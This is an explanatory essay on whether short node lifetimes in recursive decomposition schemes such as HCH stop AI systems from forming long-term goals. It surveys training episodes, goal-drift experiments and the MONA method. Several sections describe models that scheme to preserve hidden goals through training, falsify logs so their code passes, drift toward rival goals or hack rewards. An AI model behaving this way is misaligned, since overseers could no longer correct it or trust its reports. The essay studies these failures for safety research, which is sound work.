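# Short node lifetimes in recursive decomposition: do they stop long-term goals from forming?

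## What recursive decomposition is and why its nodes are short-lived

Recursive decomposition is a method for answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. Each easier question goes to a separate worker, who may split it again, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. The answers then pass back up, and each worker combines the answers they receive into their own. Researchers in AI safety took up the idea because people can train a machine by judging its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad. Splitting the work into many small steps that a person can judge might let people assess answers to questions that are too hard for anyone to assess whole.

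Each worker in such a structure, human or model, is a *node*. It receives a question, may ask sub-questions, returns an answer and ends. All the nodes that help to answer one top-level question form a *tree*. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) gives a node's lifetime as fifteen minutes to a day when a human fills the role. Such short lifetimes may make nodes safer, because a worker that exists for only fifteen minutes would seem to have no time to form long-term goals or persuade anyone of anything. However, the people who proposed these schemes had other reasons to keep nodes short-lived, and the safety argument consists of several claims that need separate evidence.

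### Humans consulting HCH

The standard model of such a tree is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post that first appeared in January 2016. In his definition, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to define a human's enlightened judgement precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

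The definition doesn't fix how long Hugh may think. Rafael Harth, in a comment under the post, observed that HCH is a family of schemes, HCH(h, t), where h is the person and t is the time that each copy of the person gets. Nobody could literally build one of these schemes, because it would take infinitely many copies of one person and, as Harth adds, Hugh's clock would have to stop whenever he asked a question and restart when the answer arrived. Because the clock stops, a node that waits a year for a reply uses none of its t while waiting. Node lifetime here therefore means the most thinking one node may do before it ends, measured in minutes for a person and in steps or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for a model.

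Another commenter, Vaniver, follows a question through the tree. Suppose the question is whether some mathematical conjecture is true. The Hugh at the top cannot prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks for each separately. A fresh copy of Hugh receives lemma A. He cannot prove it either, but he could with the smaller lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac, so he asks for those. The copy who receives Aa sees a proof, writes it out and ends. Back at A, Hugh reads the answers, each of which may be a proof, a disproof or an admission of failure, and either writes his conclusion about A or sends out new questions. The top Hugh eventually does the same with A, B and C. Since messages travel only up and down, different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without anyone noticing.

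The scheme works only if the questions get smaller as they are passed down. If each Hugh passes on his question unchanged, the result is an infinite chain in which no one does any work. Christiano conceded to a commenter that if the queries never end, the definition of HCH has a class of solutions rather than just one, and some of them may be bad. Capping the number of levels removes this ambiguity, because the lowest nodes must answer without help and each level above is then determined by the one below it.

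Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, calls the plain tree "weak HCH". In "strong HCH", the nodes can also write to one another directly and share an external memory. Zhu says Christiano came to use "HCH" alone to mean this strong version. The versions differ in their *carried state*, meaning anything that outlives a node and reaches another. This is only questions and answers in weak HCH, but in strong HCH it also includes notes, files and anything else in the shared memory.

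### How large a tree gets

If every node above the bottom level asks b questions and there are d levels in all, the top level has one node, the next has b, the next b², and the tree contains

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

nodes. A commenter called cousin_it put a concrete case to Christiano: ten levels, ten queries per node, one day of thinking each. That gives N = 1,111,111,111, or about 1.11 billion node-days, which is roughly 3 million person-years if a day means twenty-four hours of thought. Nine nodes in ten sit on the bottom level and ask nobody anything. If each node sends out all its questions together, the whole business is over in ten days. If each question has to wait for the answer to the one before, it takes the full 3 million years.

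If each node runs for ten minutes instead of a day, the same tree supplies about 21,000 person-years of thought. That is 144 times less, but each added level multiplies the total by about ten, so a designer can make up the difference with a little over two more levels. Short lifetimes therefore barely limit the total amount of thought, though they may exclude the kind that can't be split into ten-minute pieces.

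Christiano guessed that the one-day tree could start without calculus and reach roughly general relativity, at least if nodes could pass each other references to long documents. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it, who was less optimistic, argued that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus and asked what all these people would be doing in that time.

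### Factored cognition, amplification, distillation

The disagreement is about *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. It was the subject of the main project at Ought, a non-profit, and a talk from May 2018 describes the set-up. Each participant gets a workspace containing one question, where they can make notes on a scratchpad, ask sub-questions or reply. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for somebody else. Each workspace has a budget, which the participant divides among the sub-questions, and this controls the size of the tree. Participants pass long material, such as a book, as a pointer, a reference that the recipient can open where needed. Ought's researchers said that factored cognition is a research question, not an alignment method by itself. Even if thinking can be decomposed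 this way, somebody still has to explain how to use it to build a trustworthy machine.

In *amplification*, many copies of a weaker system make up a stronger one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses Amplify^H(X) to denote a human expert H working with several copies of a model X. H receives a question Q, asks X a fixed number of helpful sub-questions one at a time, and then uses the replies to compose an answer to Q. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses the sub-questions and combines the replies, with no outside score. Amplify^H(X) can outperform X alone as long as several copies coordinated by H solve problems better than one copy does.

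*Distillation* then trains X to produce in one step the answers that Amplify^H(X) produces slowly. At first X answers at random, so it gives H no useful help. X learns to copy the easiest answers, H uses those to answer slightly harder questions, X learns these too, and the process repeats, with X always trained to match a system slightly better than itself. Without distillation the tree would soon be too big to run; Ought estimates its size after n rounds of amplification to be on the order of 2^n. With distillation, if all goes well, a single model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H without anyone having to run the whole team.

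The trained model does not keep the tree structure, however. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition and that the model may learn to treat a problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because working on separate pieces is often inefficient. Zhu describes distilled systems as general agents with no HCH-like constraints on their thinking. This matters for any argument from short lifetimes, because the ten-minute limit applies to the person who supplied the first round of examples. A few rounds later, the node is a model that produces in one answer what once took a tree, so "ten minutes" describes its training data better than its computation.

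### Three reasons for a short clock

Nodes are short-lived partly because the schemes need many examples of a node at work, and long examples are expensive. Ten thousand hours of paid work would produce 60,000 answers at ten minutes each, 1,250 at a working day each, or about sixty at a month each, which is too few to train on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the proposal, attributes this reasoning to Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), writing that the simulated people run for a day because month-long runs would yield too few labelled cases. This report is second-hand. Christiano, whose replies appear throughout the document, says there that he does not accept Yudkowsky's account of his current beliefs in general, but he does not dispute this point where it comes up.

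The experiments by Christiano and colleagues fit the economic explanation. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, while their method needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a problem up. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, and the researchers say the results don't show whether people can decompose real tasks.

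A short time limit also makes the test fairer. Ought wanted to know whether a tree can match one person who works on a problem over a long time, so it chose problems where time seems to matter most, such as puzzles that people solve in the shower the next morning or exercises from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A participant given a month would just read the textbook, and their success would not show whether decomposition works. With a limit of about fifteen minutes and a different person in each workspace, the tree can only pass on understanding through written messages. In its talk, Ought claims this guarantees that no "unobserved latent state" builds up over time.

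That guarantee is partly about safety, but it concerns whether people can see the steps and has little to do with any goals a node might have. If every step is explicit, a bad outcome can only come from a sequence of steps that people endorsed. Ought's researchers thought this was a better starting point than training on results alone, but still "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour.

Zhu gives the clearest safety reason for limiting a system's time. The process begins with an assistant that answers questions and has a wide knowledge of the world. Zhu writes that its designers could restrict it, for example by "limiting how long it gets to reflect when it answers ...". They could then train it to be corrigible, trusting that it was too limited to do anything dangerous that its overseer would fail to recognise. This argument covers only the weak initial system, and the next step in the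 FAQ is to build arbitrarily capable systems out of it. The argument also concerns only whether the overseer can recognise dangerous behaviour, so it leaves open whether the system has goals of its own.

It is crucial that the agents be corrigible. A corrigible agent tries to help the people in charge, which includes keeping them informed and able to correct it. Zhu motivates the idea with a chain of delegation in which one well-meaning assistant asks another to see to something, who asks another, until a hundred layers down somebody is working from a badly distorted version of the original wish. Good intentions alone do not prevent this distortion, but an agent might prevent it if it is also cautious about whether it is really helping and checks back when unsure. Zhu reports Christiano's intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core which people could impart to a powerful system, and that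 a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more so. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if this proved wrong.

None of that depends on t. Christiano's definition of HCH includes no time limit, and his case for safety depends on the nodes having good character and on combining them in a way that preserves it (Yudkowsky doubts that good parts add up to a good whole). As Saunders reads him, Christiano proposed to guard against inputs that corrupt a node by restricting what the node may see, not how long it may think. Safety was one reason for short lifetimes, but there is no sign in the written record that it came first.

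### What the safety claim asserts

In its strong form the claim would be that short lifetimes are enough, on their own, to keep long-term goals and manipulation out of a tree. Zhu does not say this. Nor does Saunders, nor do Ought's researchers in their talk, nor does Christiano in the post that defines HCH. It is an inference that the design invites, and a tempting one, because anybody can impose a time limit and check that it held, which is more than one can say for a corrigible character. It comes apart into four claims:

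- No long-term goal forms in a node while it runs.
- No goal survives the node that had it.
- The tree as a whole pursues no long-term goal.
- No node can manipulate another in the time it has.

These can fail separately. A node might form a goal within minutes that disappears when the node ends, or it might write the goal into its answer, where the next node reads it. A tree might work steadily towards a goal that none of its nodes has, with each node working only on its own question. Manipulation does not require a long-term goal, because a node that wants only to have its answer accepted already has a motive to mislead whoever reads it.

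All four also leave out what a node already has when it starts. A person begins a ten-minute task with attachments formed over decades, and a trained model begins with whatever it acquired in training. A long-term goal could therefore influence a node from the start, even if no goal forms while the node runs.

Much of the appeal of the strong claim probably comes from confusing node lifetime with *goal horizon*. Node lifetime is how much thinking a node may do, and goal horizon is how far into the future an agent cares about outcomes. A thermostat can run for thirty years while responding only to the current room temperature, and a dying man with fifteen minutes to dictate his will may care only about what happens to his grandchildren after his death. Shortening t reduces the planning a node can do for a distant outcome, but it doesn't shorten the node's goal horizon. A node asked to compare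 two pension schemes can spend its entire ten minutes on the state of the fund in 2080.

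## How a time limit acts on goals that form while a node is thinking

A time limit doesn't affect goals that a node already has when it starts. It is more likely to work against goals that form during the run. Suppose a node starts with no aim beyond answering its question, thinks for ten minutes and ends. To become dangerous through its own thinking, it would have to form a long-term goal, work out how to pursue it and act on it within those ten minutes.

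### The case for a short life

Planning takes time because later thoughts depend on earlier ones, so running extra copies in parallel doesn't shorten the sequence. If each thought takes five seconds, a node can have 120 in a row in ten minutes. That may be enough to compare two pension schemes, but probably not enough to plan how to take control of a pension fund, with all the contingencies involved. But pursuing a distant goal doesn't always require long planning. A node that wants one scheme to win can simply recommend it, which takes a single thought, and a node that already knows a suitable plan doesn't have to work one out.

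Long projects also need memory. A person who is writing a book or plotting a coup builds each day on what they worked out the day before. If a node formed a goal and then ended, the next node would have to start again from nothing, unless some of the project survived in notes, files or the wording of an answer. It is a strong assumption that none of it would survive, because the tree works by passing text between nodes.

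A node that cares only about what happens to itself also has little motive to invest in the future. An employee who expects to be around next year may give something up now for a later benefit, but a node with ten minutes to run won't be there to receive it. If the node cares about the state of the world, or thinks of the next copy as itself, it has as much reason to invest as anyone. Training could remove the motive more directly. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu describes an agent that learns to seek short-term approval, roughly the score from 1 to 5 that its overseer would give each action on just seeing it. Such an agent would gain nothing by accepting a low score now for a high one later. This is a result of how the overseer gives the reward, so it would apply equally to an agent that ran for a year.

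The last argument for short lifetimes is that they limit reflection. Somebody who spends months asking what it means to be helpful may reach a view of it that their employer would not recognise, and ten minutes leaves less time for this. This assumes that values change gradually, in proportion to time spent thinking, but some changes are sudden. A nurse who reads in a patient's file that a colleague falsified the doses can form a new goal immediately and may pursue it for years.

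The nurse's example points to a weakness in the whole case. A goal can form almost instantly, but developing it and carrying it out take time. A short life therefore makes a node unlikely to complete a long project of its own, provided it starts without one and leaves nothing behind. A short life is a much weaker reason to think that no long-term goal will form.

### Turning the dial

In a thought experiment from 2019, a model takes any question and returns the answer that an average person would give after thinking about it for a time t. Its developers took no special safety measures in training. The operator chooses t, which corresponds to node lifetime, for each question. There is no upper limit on t, and the cost of a run is proportional to it. The question is whether one run of 1,000 days is more dangerous than many runs of ten minutes. If the model thinks round the clock, a 1,000-day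 run costs the same as 144,000 ten-minute runs.

Long thinking may be only short thinking repeated, with the results written down in between. If so, a *relay* of 144,000 nodes, each continuing from the written progress of the one before, would do the same work as the single long run and carry much the same risks. Its one advantage would be that somebody could read what the nodes passed on.

If long thinking differs in kind from short thinking, a model that imitates a long-thinking person could be dangerous in two ways. It might imitate the person faithfully, including how the person changes. Somebody who has thought about one question for almost three years will probably have different attachments by the end, and the answer will come from this changed person. Or the model might imitate the person badly. Its training examples cover the states of mind that people reach within ten minutes, so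 it has to extrapolate beyond that. Extrapolation works for multiplication, where long problems follow the same rules as short ones. It would fail if people enter unfamiliar modes of thought after a week, because the model would have no examples of them.

A short time limit avoids both dangers and keeps the model close to the cases it has been tested on. This seems to be the most solid safety benefit of a time limit, although it concerns unreliable behaviour in general more than goals. Nobody knows where the threshold lies. It could be an hour or a month, and it may vary by question.

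The time limit changes little about the model itself. The same dial that sets it to ten minutes can set it to 1,000 days, so a model that is safe only at ten minutes stays safe only while somebody keeps the setting low. Such a model would also have learned from books and papers that people took years to write, so even a ten-minute answer could draw on the results of much longer thought, and on any goals the model acquired in training.

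### Copies that return to a saved state

The idea of keeping minds trustworthy by running them briefly is older than HCH. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied it to emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, accurate enough to do the same work. Operators would save an emulation at a moment of peak alertness, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. Part of the attraction is productivity. No copy is ever tired or bored, which Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

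The same procedure could produce workers with trusted motives. Testers would examine copies of the saved mind using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. A copy left running might change its values as its experiences diverged from those of the other copies. Shulman suggests that the copies could consent to being deleted after a limited time, before this happens, and replaced with a fresh copy from the saved state.

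Starting each worker from a state that somebody has examined is a stronger safeguard than a time limit alone. A test result is good evidence about a mind ten minutes later, but it becomes poor evidence over ten years. Language models allow something similar, since every node can start from the same trained model. However, any flaw that the testers miss will be present in every copy.

Short-lived copies in Shulman's paper also serve long-term goals. The paper describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Resetting the members protects those aims from change. Shulman imagines billions of copies of one saved state staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, each replaced after a short period of work. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The arrangement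 could last indefinitely because no copy works for long.

Some jobs need more learning than a short run allows. For these, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after the emulation has learned what it needs, and making the short-lived copies from that. The new snapshot would also include any change in values that came with the learning, so the testers would have to start again.

### Drift in language-model agents

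Whether values drift with time is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study one version of it, *goal drift*, in language models. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months of trading, the model received news and prices and could buy or sell. Some stocks served the assigned goal and others served a competing one, such as profit. The main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that served the assigned goal, compared with an undisturbed run. If that share was 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2.

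In one test, the models received emails and news articles over 30 steps that argued for the competing goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Explicitly telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift considerably.

A second test resembles an agent becoming absorbed in a sub-task. Each model had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. All four models drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens).

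Drift seems to depend on more than the length of the text. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that models tend to copy the pattern of behaviour already in their context, but called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a time limit helps by keeping the record of past behaviour short, and it stops helping once a new node reads an old node's record.

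*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. Under the same kind of pressure for 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently pursued the assigned goal. The models had only just taken over, so their own running time could not explain the drift.

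The effect of length also varies with the task. In the investment simulation, most models drifted more after a temporary phase of 32 steps than after one of 16. But in a simulated emergency room, where the model had to rank patients, most of the recent models stayed close to the assigned goal in 45-step runs under pressure.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve requests in a row under a standing instruction, while comments in the code argued against that instruction. In one setting, the instruction favoured speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was violating it in all ten runs by the ninth request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely violated it. Across the experiments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted mainly towards security and privacy, which they already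 seem to value. Where violations occurred at all, they were substantially more common with the comments than in runs of the same requests without them, so persuasion accounts for much of the drift. Some models violated one instruction more often as a run went on even without the comments, but the researchers suspected that these were failures of ability rather than deliberate departures.

The researchers supplied both the assigned goal and its rival, so none of these agents invented a goal. In the programming experiments, the rival also matched something the models had probably learned in training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says drift occurs when a temporary sub-goal comes to dominate the overall task, which fits much of this behaviour. Many of the models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the correct goal after a switch and put new money into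 the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, which looks like poor execution of the assigned goal.

Some models did seem to adopt the rival goal, though. When Arike and colleagues asked each model at the end of a run what goal it was following, GPT-4o mini stated one at odds with its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. So a model can take up a goal that it encounters while running. The experiments don't test whether it would come to care about a more distant future, which is what the safety claim is about.

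Another study asks what failures look like after long reasoning. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs from run to run, as it would if the model steadily pursued the wrong goal, and variance is the part that changes. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance became. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. The finding is evidence against the idea that a model settles into a consistent hidden goal as it thinks, and it suggests that a short time limit would mostly prevent erratic mistakes. It doesn't rule out hidden goals, because results could also vary between runs if each run steadily pursued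 a different goal.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft tried a lifetime limit on the chatbot it had recently added to its search engine, Bing. Fortune (2023), citing the Washington Post, reported that the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that a user was a journalist. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft believed this was partly because very long sessions confused the model.

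Microsoft then limited each session to five turns (a question and a reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Users had to clear the context at the end of each session. The company expected this to cause little disruption, because the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media, and said that within about a week Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day and was planning longer chats.

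Microsoft's five-turn limit resembles a short node lifetime, but it was meant to address confusion and loss of tone. An angry reply is weak evidence of a new goal, and the reported outburst came after only "several questions", so the limit might not have prevented it. The case is better evidence about whether such limits last, since users wanted longer conversations and Microsoft began to relax the cap almost at once.

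### How many tokens make ten minutes

The limit on Bing counted turns, the drift experiments counted steps and tokens, and the original proposals counted minutes of a person's time. Converting between these units gives very different limits, depending on what the designer holds constant.

One way to give a model the equivalent of a person's ten minutes is to match the amount of text. A person thinking aloud at 150 words a minute produces 1,500 words in ten minutes, or about 2,000 tokens. Another way is to let the model run for ten minutes. Generation speeds vary widely with the model and the hardware, but at 100 tokens per second a model writes 60,000 tokens, thirty times as much as the person, and at 50 tokens per second it writes fifteen times as much.

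A third approach is to match the work done. Arike and colleagues noted in 2025 that tasks that take a human expert an hour could require models to output millions of tokens. If an hour of expert work corresponds to two million tokens, ten minutes corresponds to about 330,000, which a model generating 100 tokens per second would take 56 minutes to produce. On these figures the model is slower than the expert, even though it produces far more text.

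In the longest runs of the investment simulation, 64 steps came to just over 90,000 tokens, or about 1,400 per step, including text that the model read but didn't write.

| What "ten minutes" holds constant | Tokens | Equivalent steps in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text a person could speak | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| Running time at 100 tokens per second | 60,000 | 43 |
| Work an expert does in ten minutes, at two million tokens per hour of work | 330,000 | 236 |

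Published task horizons do not show which row to use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Sixteen hours of human work would fill 96 ten-minute nodes, but the figure measures the task's difficulty, not how long the model ran, so nobody can infer from it how much a model would accomplish in ten minutes.

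A cap on tokens suits an argument about serial thought better than a cap on minutes, because faster hardware fits more thinking into the same ten minutes. GPT-4o mini, for example, drifted substantially after 16 steps. At 1,400 tokens per step, that is about 22,500 tokens, which would take less than four minutes even if the model had to write all of them. A ten-minute timer would not have stopped the run before it drifted, whereas a 2,000-token cap would have ended it during the second step.

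## Goals a node already has when it starts

Even a cap of 2,000 tokens limits only what a node does after it starts. Suppose an engineer who has campaigned against nuclear power for thirty years gets ten minutes to list the risks of a proposed reactor. She already has a goal and knows which risks frighten people, so she doesn't need time to form a goal or to plan. The time limit stops her from gathering new evidence or working out an elaborate deception, but she needs neither to write a slanted paragraph that could help decide whether the plant runs for the next sixty years.

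A trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape its responses, are the same at the start of every run, whatever limit the operator sets. They also reflect far more text than a run can add. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, estimate that an average worker takes in about two million tokens a year, while a future model might train on about a trillion, which is 500 million times as much as a 2,000-token run. They conclude that training will determine many of a model's basic capabilities before it starts work, and the same may be true of its goals.

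Nobody can shorten a human node's past, but developers could apply the time limit to a model's training by using only tasks that last ten minutes. This may not produce a model that cares only about the next ten minutes.

### What counts as a training episode

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. Developers usually divide this training into episodes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. An *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring the consequences. If training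 runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because no update to the weights can respond to anything that happens after training ends.

Developers can easily mistake one for the other. For example, an agent might have a choice each day between taking one point for itself and giving ten points to the next day's agent. If the developers call each day an episode, they may expect training to produce an agent that always takes the point. Krueger and colleagues (2020), whose experiments Carlsmith describes, found that simple agents learned to do this under one basic training method. Under another method, Q-learning, some agents gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the method ignores rewards from later days. Q-learning tracks the average reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives will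 start most days with ten points from the day before, and those points count toward the average for giving, which raises it.

Selection among models can also extend the incentive beyond a single episode. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and developers who keep the one that does best in the last game. If agents could do better in the last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour those that did, although the effect may be much weaker than that of the training updates.

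In a tree, the length of the incentivized episode depends on how developers reward the nodes. If they score each node's answer as soon as it arrives, the episode can be as short as the node's life. If they reward every node according to the tree's final answer, a bottom-level node's reward depends on what other nodes do long after it has ended.

### Why a goal can outlast the reward

Developers who measure the incentivized episode correctly learn only what training directly rewards. Suppose they train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal "get the most coins in the next ten minutes" or "get the most coins over all time". If both goals produce the same behaviour during those ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly select for the shorter-term one. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution. Natural selection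 has operated for only a few billion years and can't respond to events a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence the world on that timescale.

Long-term goals might even be the default, because goals do not usually come with a time limit. Carlsmith points out that a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and may still want this after the five minutes are up. Making a model indifferent to everything after a deadline would take extra work, and developers may not know how to do it.

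The main counterargument is that training penalises a long-term goal whenever that goal reduces short-term reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for somebody to solve the problem within the next century, it gets no marks. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering the coin collector a choice between a few coins now and many coins after the episode, and penalising it for waiting.

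Carlsmith thinks this should often work before a model has *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and how its training works. After that, a model whose goal was to collect coins over all time might recognise the offer as a test and take the few coins now, so that training would not change its goal. It would then score as well as a model with no long-term goal.

A model may represent time differently than people do. Training may teach it to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens, which have no fixed relation to calendar time because a user can wait a month before replying, and developers can pause a training run or speed up a simulation. Carlsmith suspects that this makes goals beyond the episode more likely, because a goal confined to the episode has to respect a calendar-time limit that the model may never have learned.

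The same mismatch affects node lifetime. A node uses no tokens while it waits for answers, so one that has learned to care about everything until its 2,000-token budget runs out could have goals that extend a year ahead.

### Whether shorter episodes make long-term goals less likely

Shortening the training episode changes less than one might expect, because the basic argument against long-term goals, as Carlsmith notes, applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. In both cases, training doesn't reward a model for caring about the year five trillion, and penalises it if it gives up reward in the episode for the sake of that year.

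He nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks practises predicting and attending to distant consequences, and it could use those habits to pursue a long-term goal. He also has a vaguer intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model used to thinking a year ahead is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one used to thinking five minutes ahead. By this reasoning, short episodes do help, mostly because they leave a model less practised at pursuing a long-term goal.

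Much of that benefit disappears if developers use short episodes to teach long-term aims. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year to score each attempt, but it can reward the model today for decisions that look likely to be profitable next year. If this works, the model learns a year-long goal from training episodes that last minutes. The overseer may also reward a somewhat different long-term goal from the one intended, because they may see that a plan looks profitable without seeing the harm it would do to others.

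Safety training does something similar. In Carlsmith's example, a lab may train a model on short conversations to refuse to help build bombs, but it wants the model to refuse even if the bomb would go off in ten years. The lab is deliberately giving the model a concern that outlasts the conversation. A node that cared about nothing after its ten minutes would lack this concern. It would have no objection to advice that poisoned a town's drinking water a century later, so somebody else would have to check for such effects. It therefore isn't obvious that designers should want the shortest possible goal horizon, even if they could get it.

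### Barak and Edelman's case for short-term systems

Barak and Edelman, writing in the GPT-3 era, argue that developers can get most of the benefit of AI from systems with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if people can judge its result on its own merits, as with a piece of software, a bridge design or a won game of chess. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out, which may take years and involve many people. Their main example is running a company.

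Barak and Edelman argue that AI systems with long-term goals could take control from humanity only if they were far more useful than all other systems in several key fields. Otherwise, a rogue system would face people helped by equally capable systems with short-term goals.

They doubt that long-term systems would have such an advantage. Predictions become less reliable further into the future, as weather forecasts do, and eventually a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They also take Swedish army test scores as a sign that long-range leadership depends less on raw cognitive skill. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had averaged 6.7, while future doctors had averaged 7.4. The scores are weak evidence, because running a company also takes experience and social skills that the test did not measure.

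Their argument about training is more relevant to nodes. If a model is rewarded only after many steps, and a mistake at any step can make success impossible, it rarely gets useful feedback. With a 10% chance of such a mistake at each step, it finishes a ten-step task about 35% of the time and a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train many powerful systems on short tasks. They add that such training will not consistently produce a long-term goal unless that goal is correlated with the short-term objective.

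They illustrate this with a programming model that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could accept a low score for writing a faulty test so that its later work passes easily. They think the worry is unfounded if training rewards each task separately, because the model never learns to sacrifice its score on one task to raise its score on another. They say that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". They concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they think this would be easier to avoid than aligning a system that is meant to care about the long term.

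Christiano, replying to the essay, agreed that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and that a deliberate focus on narrow systems could significantly delay when alignment problems become fatal. But he thought long-term goals could arise even if nobody wanted them, because they lead a model to score well. A model that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training, and understood that a low score would lead to changes in its weights, would have a reason to score as well as possible so that the goal survived into deployment. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, whereas only a narrow range of short-term goals, essentially "get a good score", would produce equally good behaviour. Training on a short task could therefore favour a long-term goal, and tests of behaviour would not distinguish it from a short-term one.

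Christiano also described a more gradual route. Suppose a company rewards a model for code that appears to work well in its first hour, and the model learns to falsify the logs. The company discovers this months later and adds the case to the training data as something to avoid. The model may learn not to falsify logs, or it may learn only to avoid falsifying them in ways that people will eventually discover. In the second case, the company's correction has lengthened the model's goal horizon. Christiano gave the first route about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem. For the second, he loosely guessed a 40% chance that tampering such as falsifying logs would become a significant problem, but he gave no figure for the longer goal horizon that correcting it might produce.

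Edelman replied that this reasoning about what training will favour is speculative, and that deceptive models would have to emerge almost every time to defeat the essay's argument. That is a fair defence of a claim about AI in general, where honest short-term systems could help contain the others. It is a weaker defence for a single tree, because every node may run on the same model. The tree's builder needs that particular model to have no long-term goals, and Christiano's argument implies that good behaviour in training would not show this.

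### MONA: shortening the incentive

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to keep the training incentive short while letting the run be as long as the task requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It targets *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that take several steps. Ordinary RL trains a model to choose the action at step i that maximises

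r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + …

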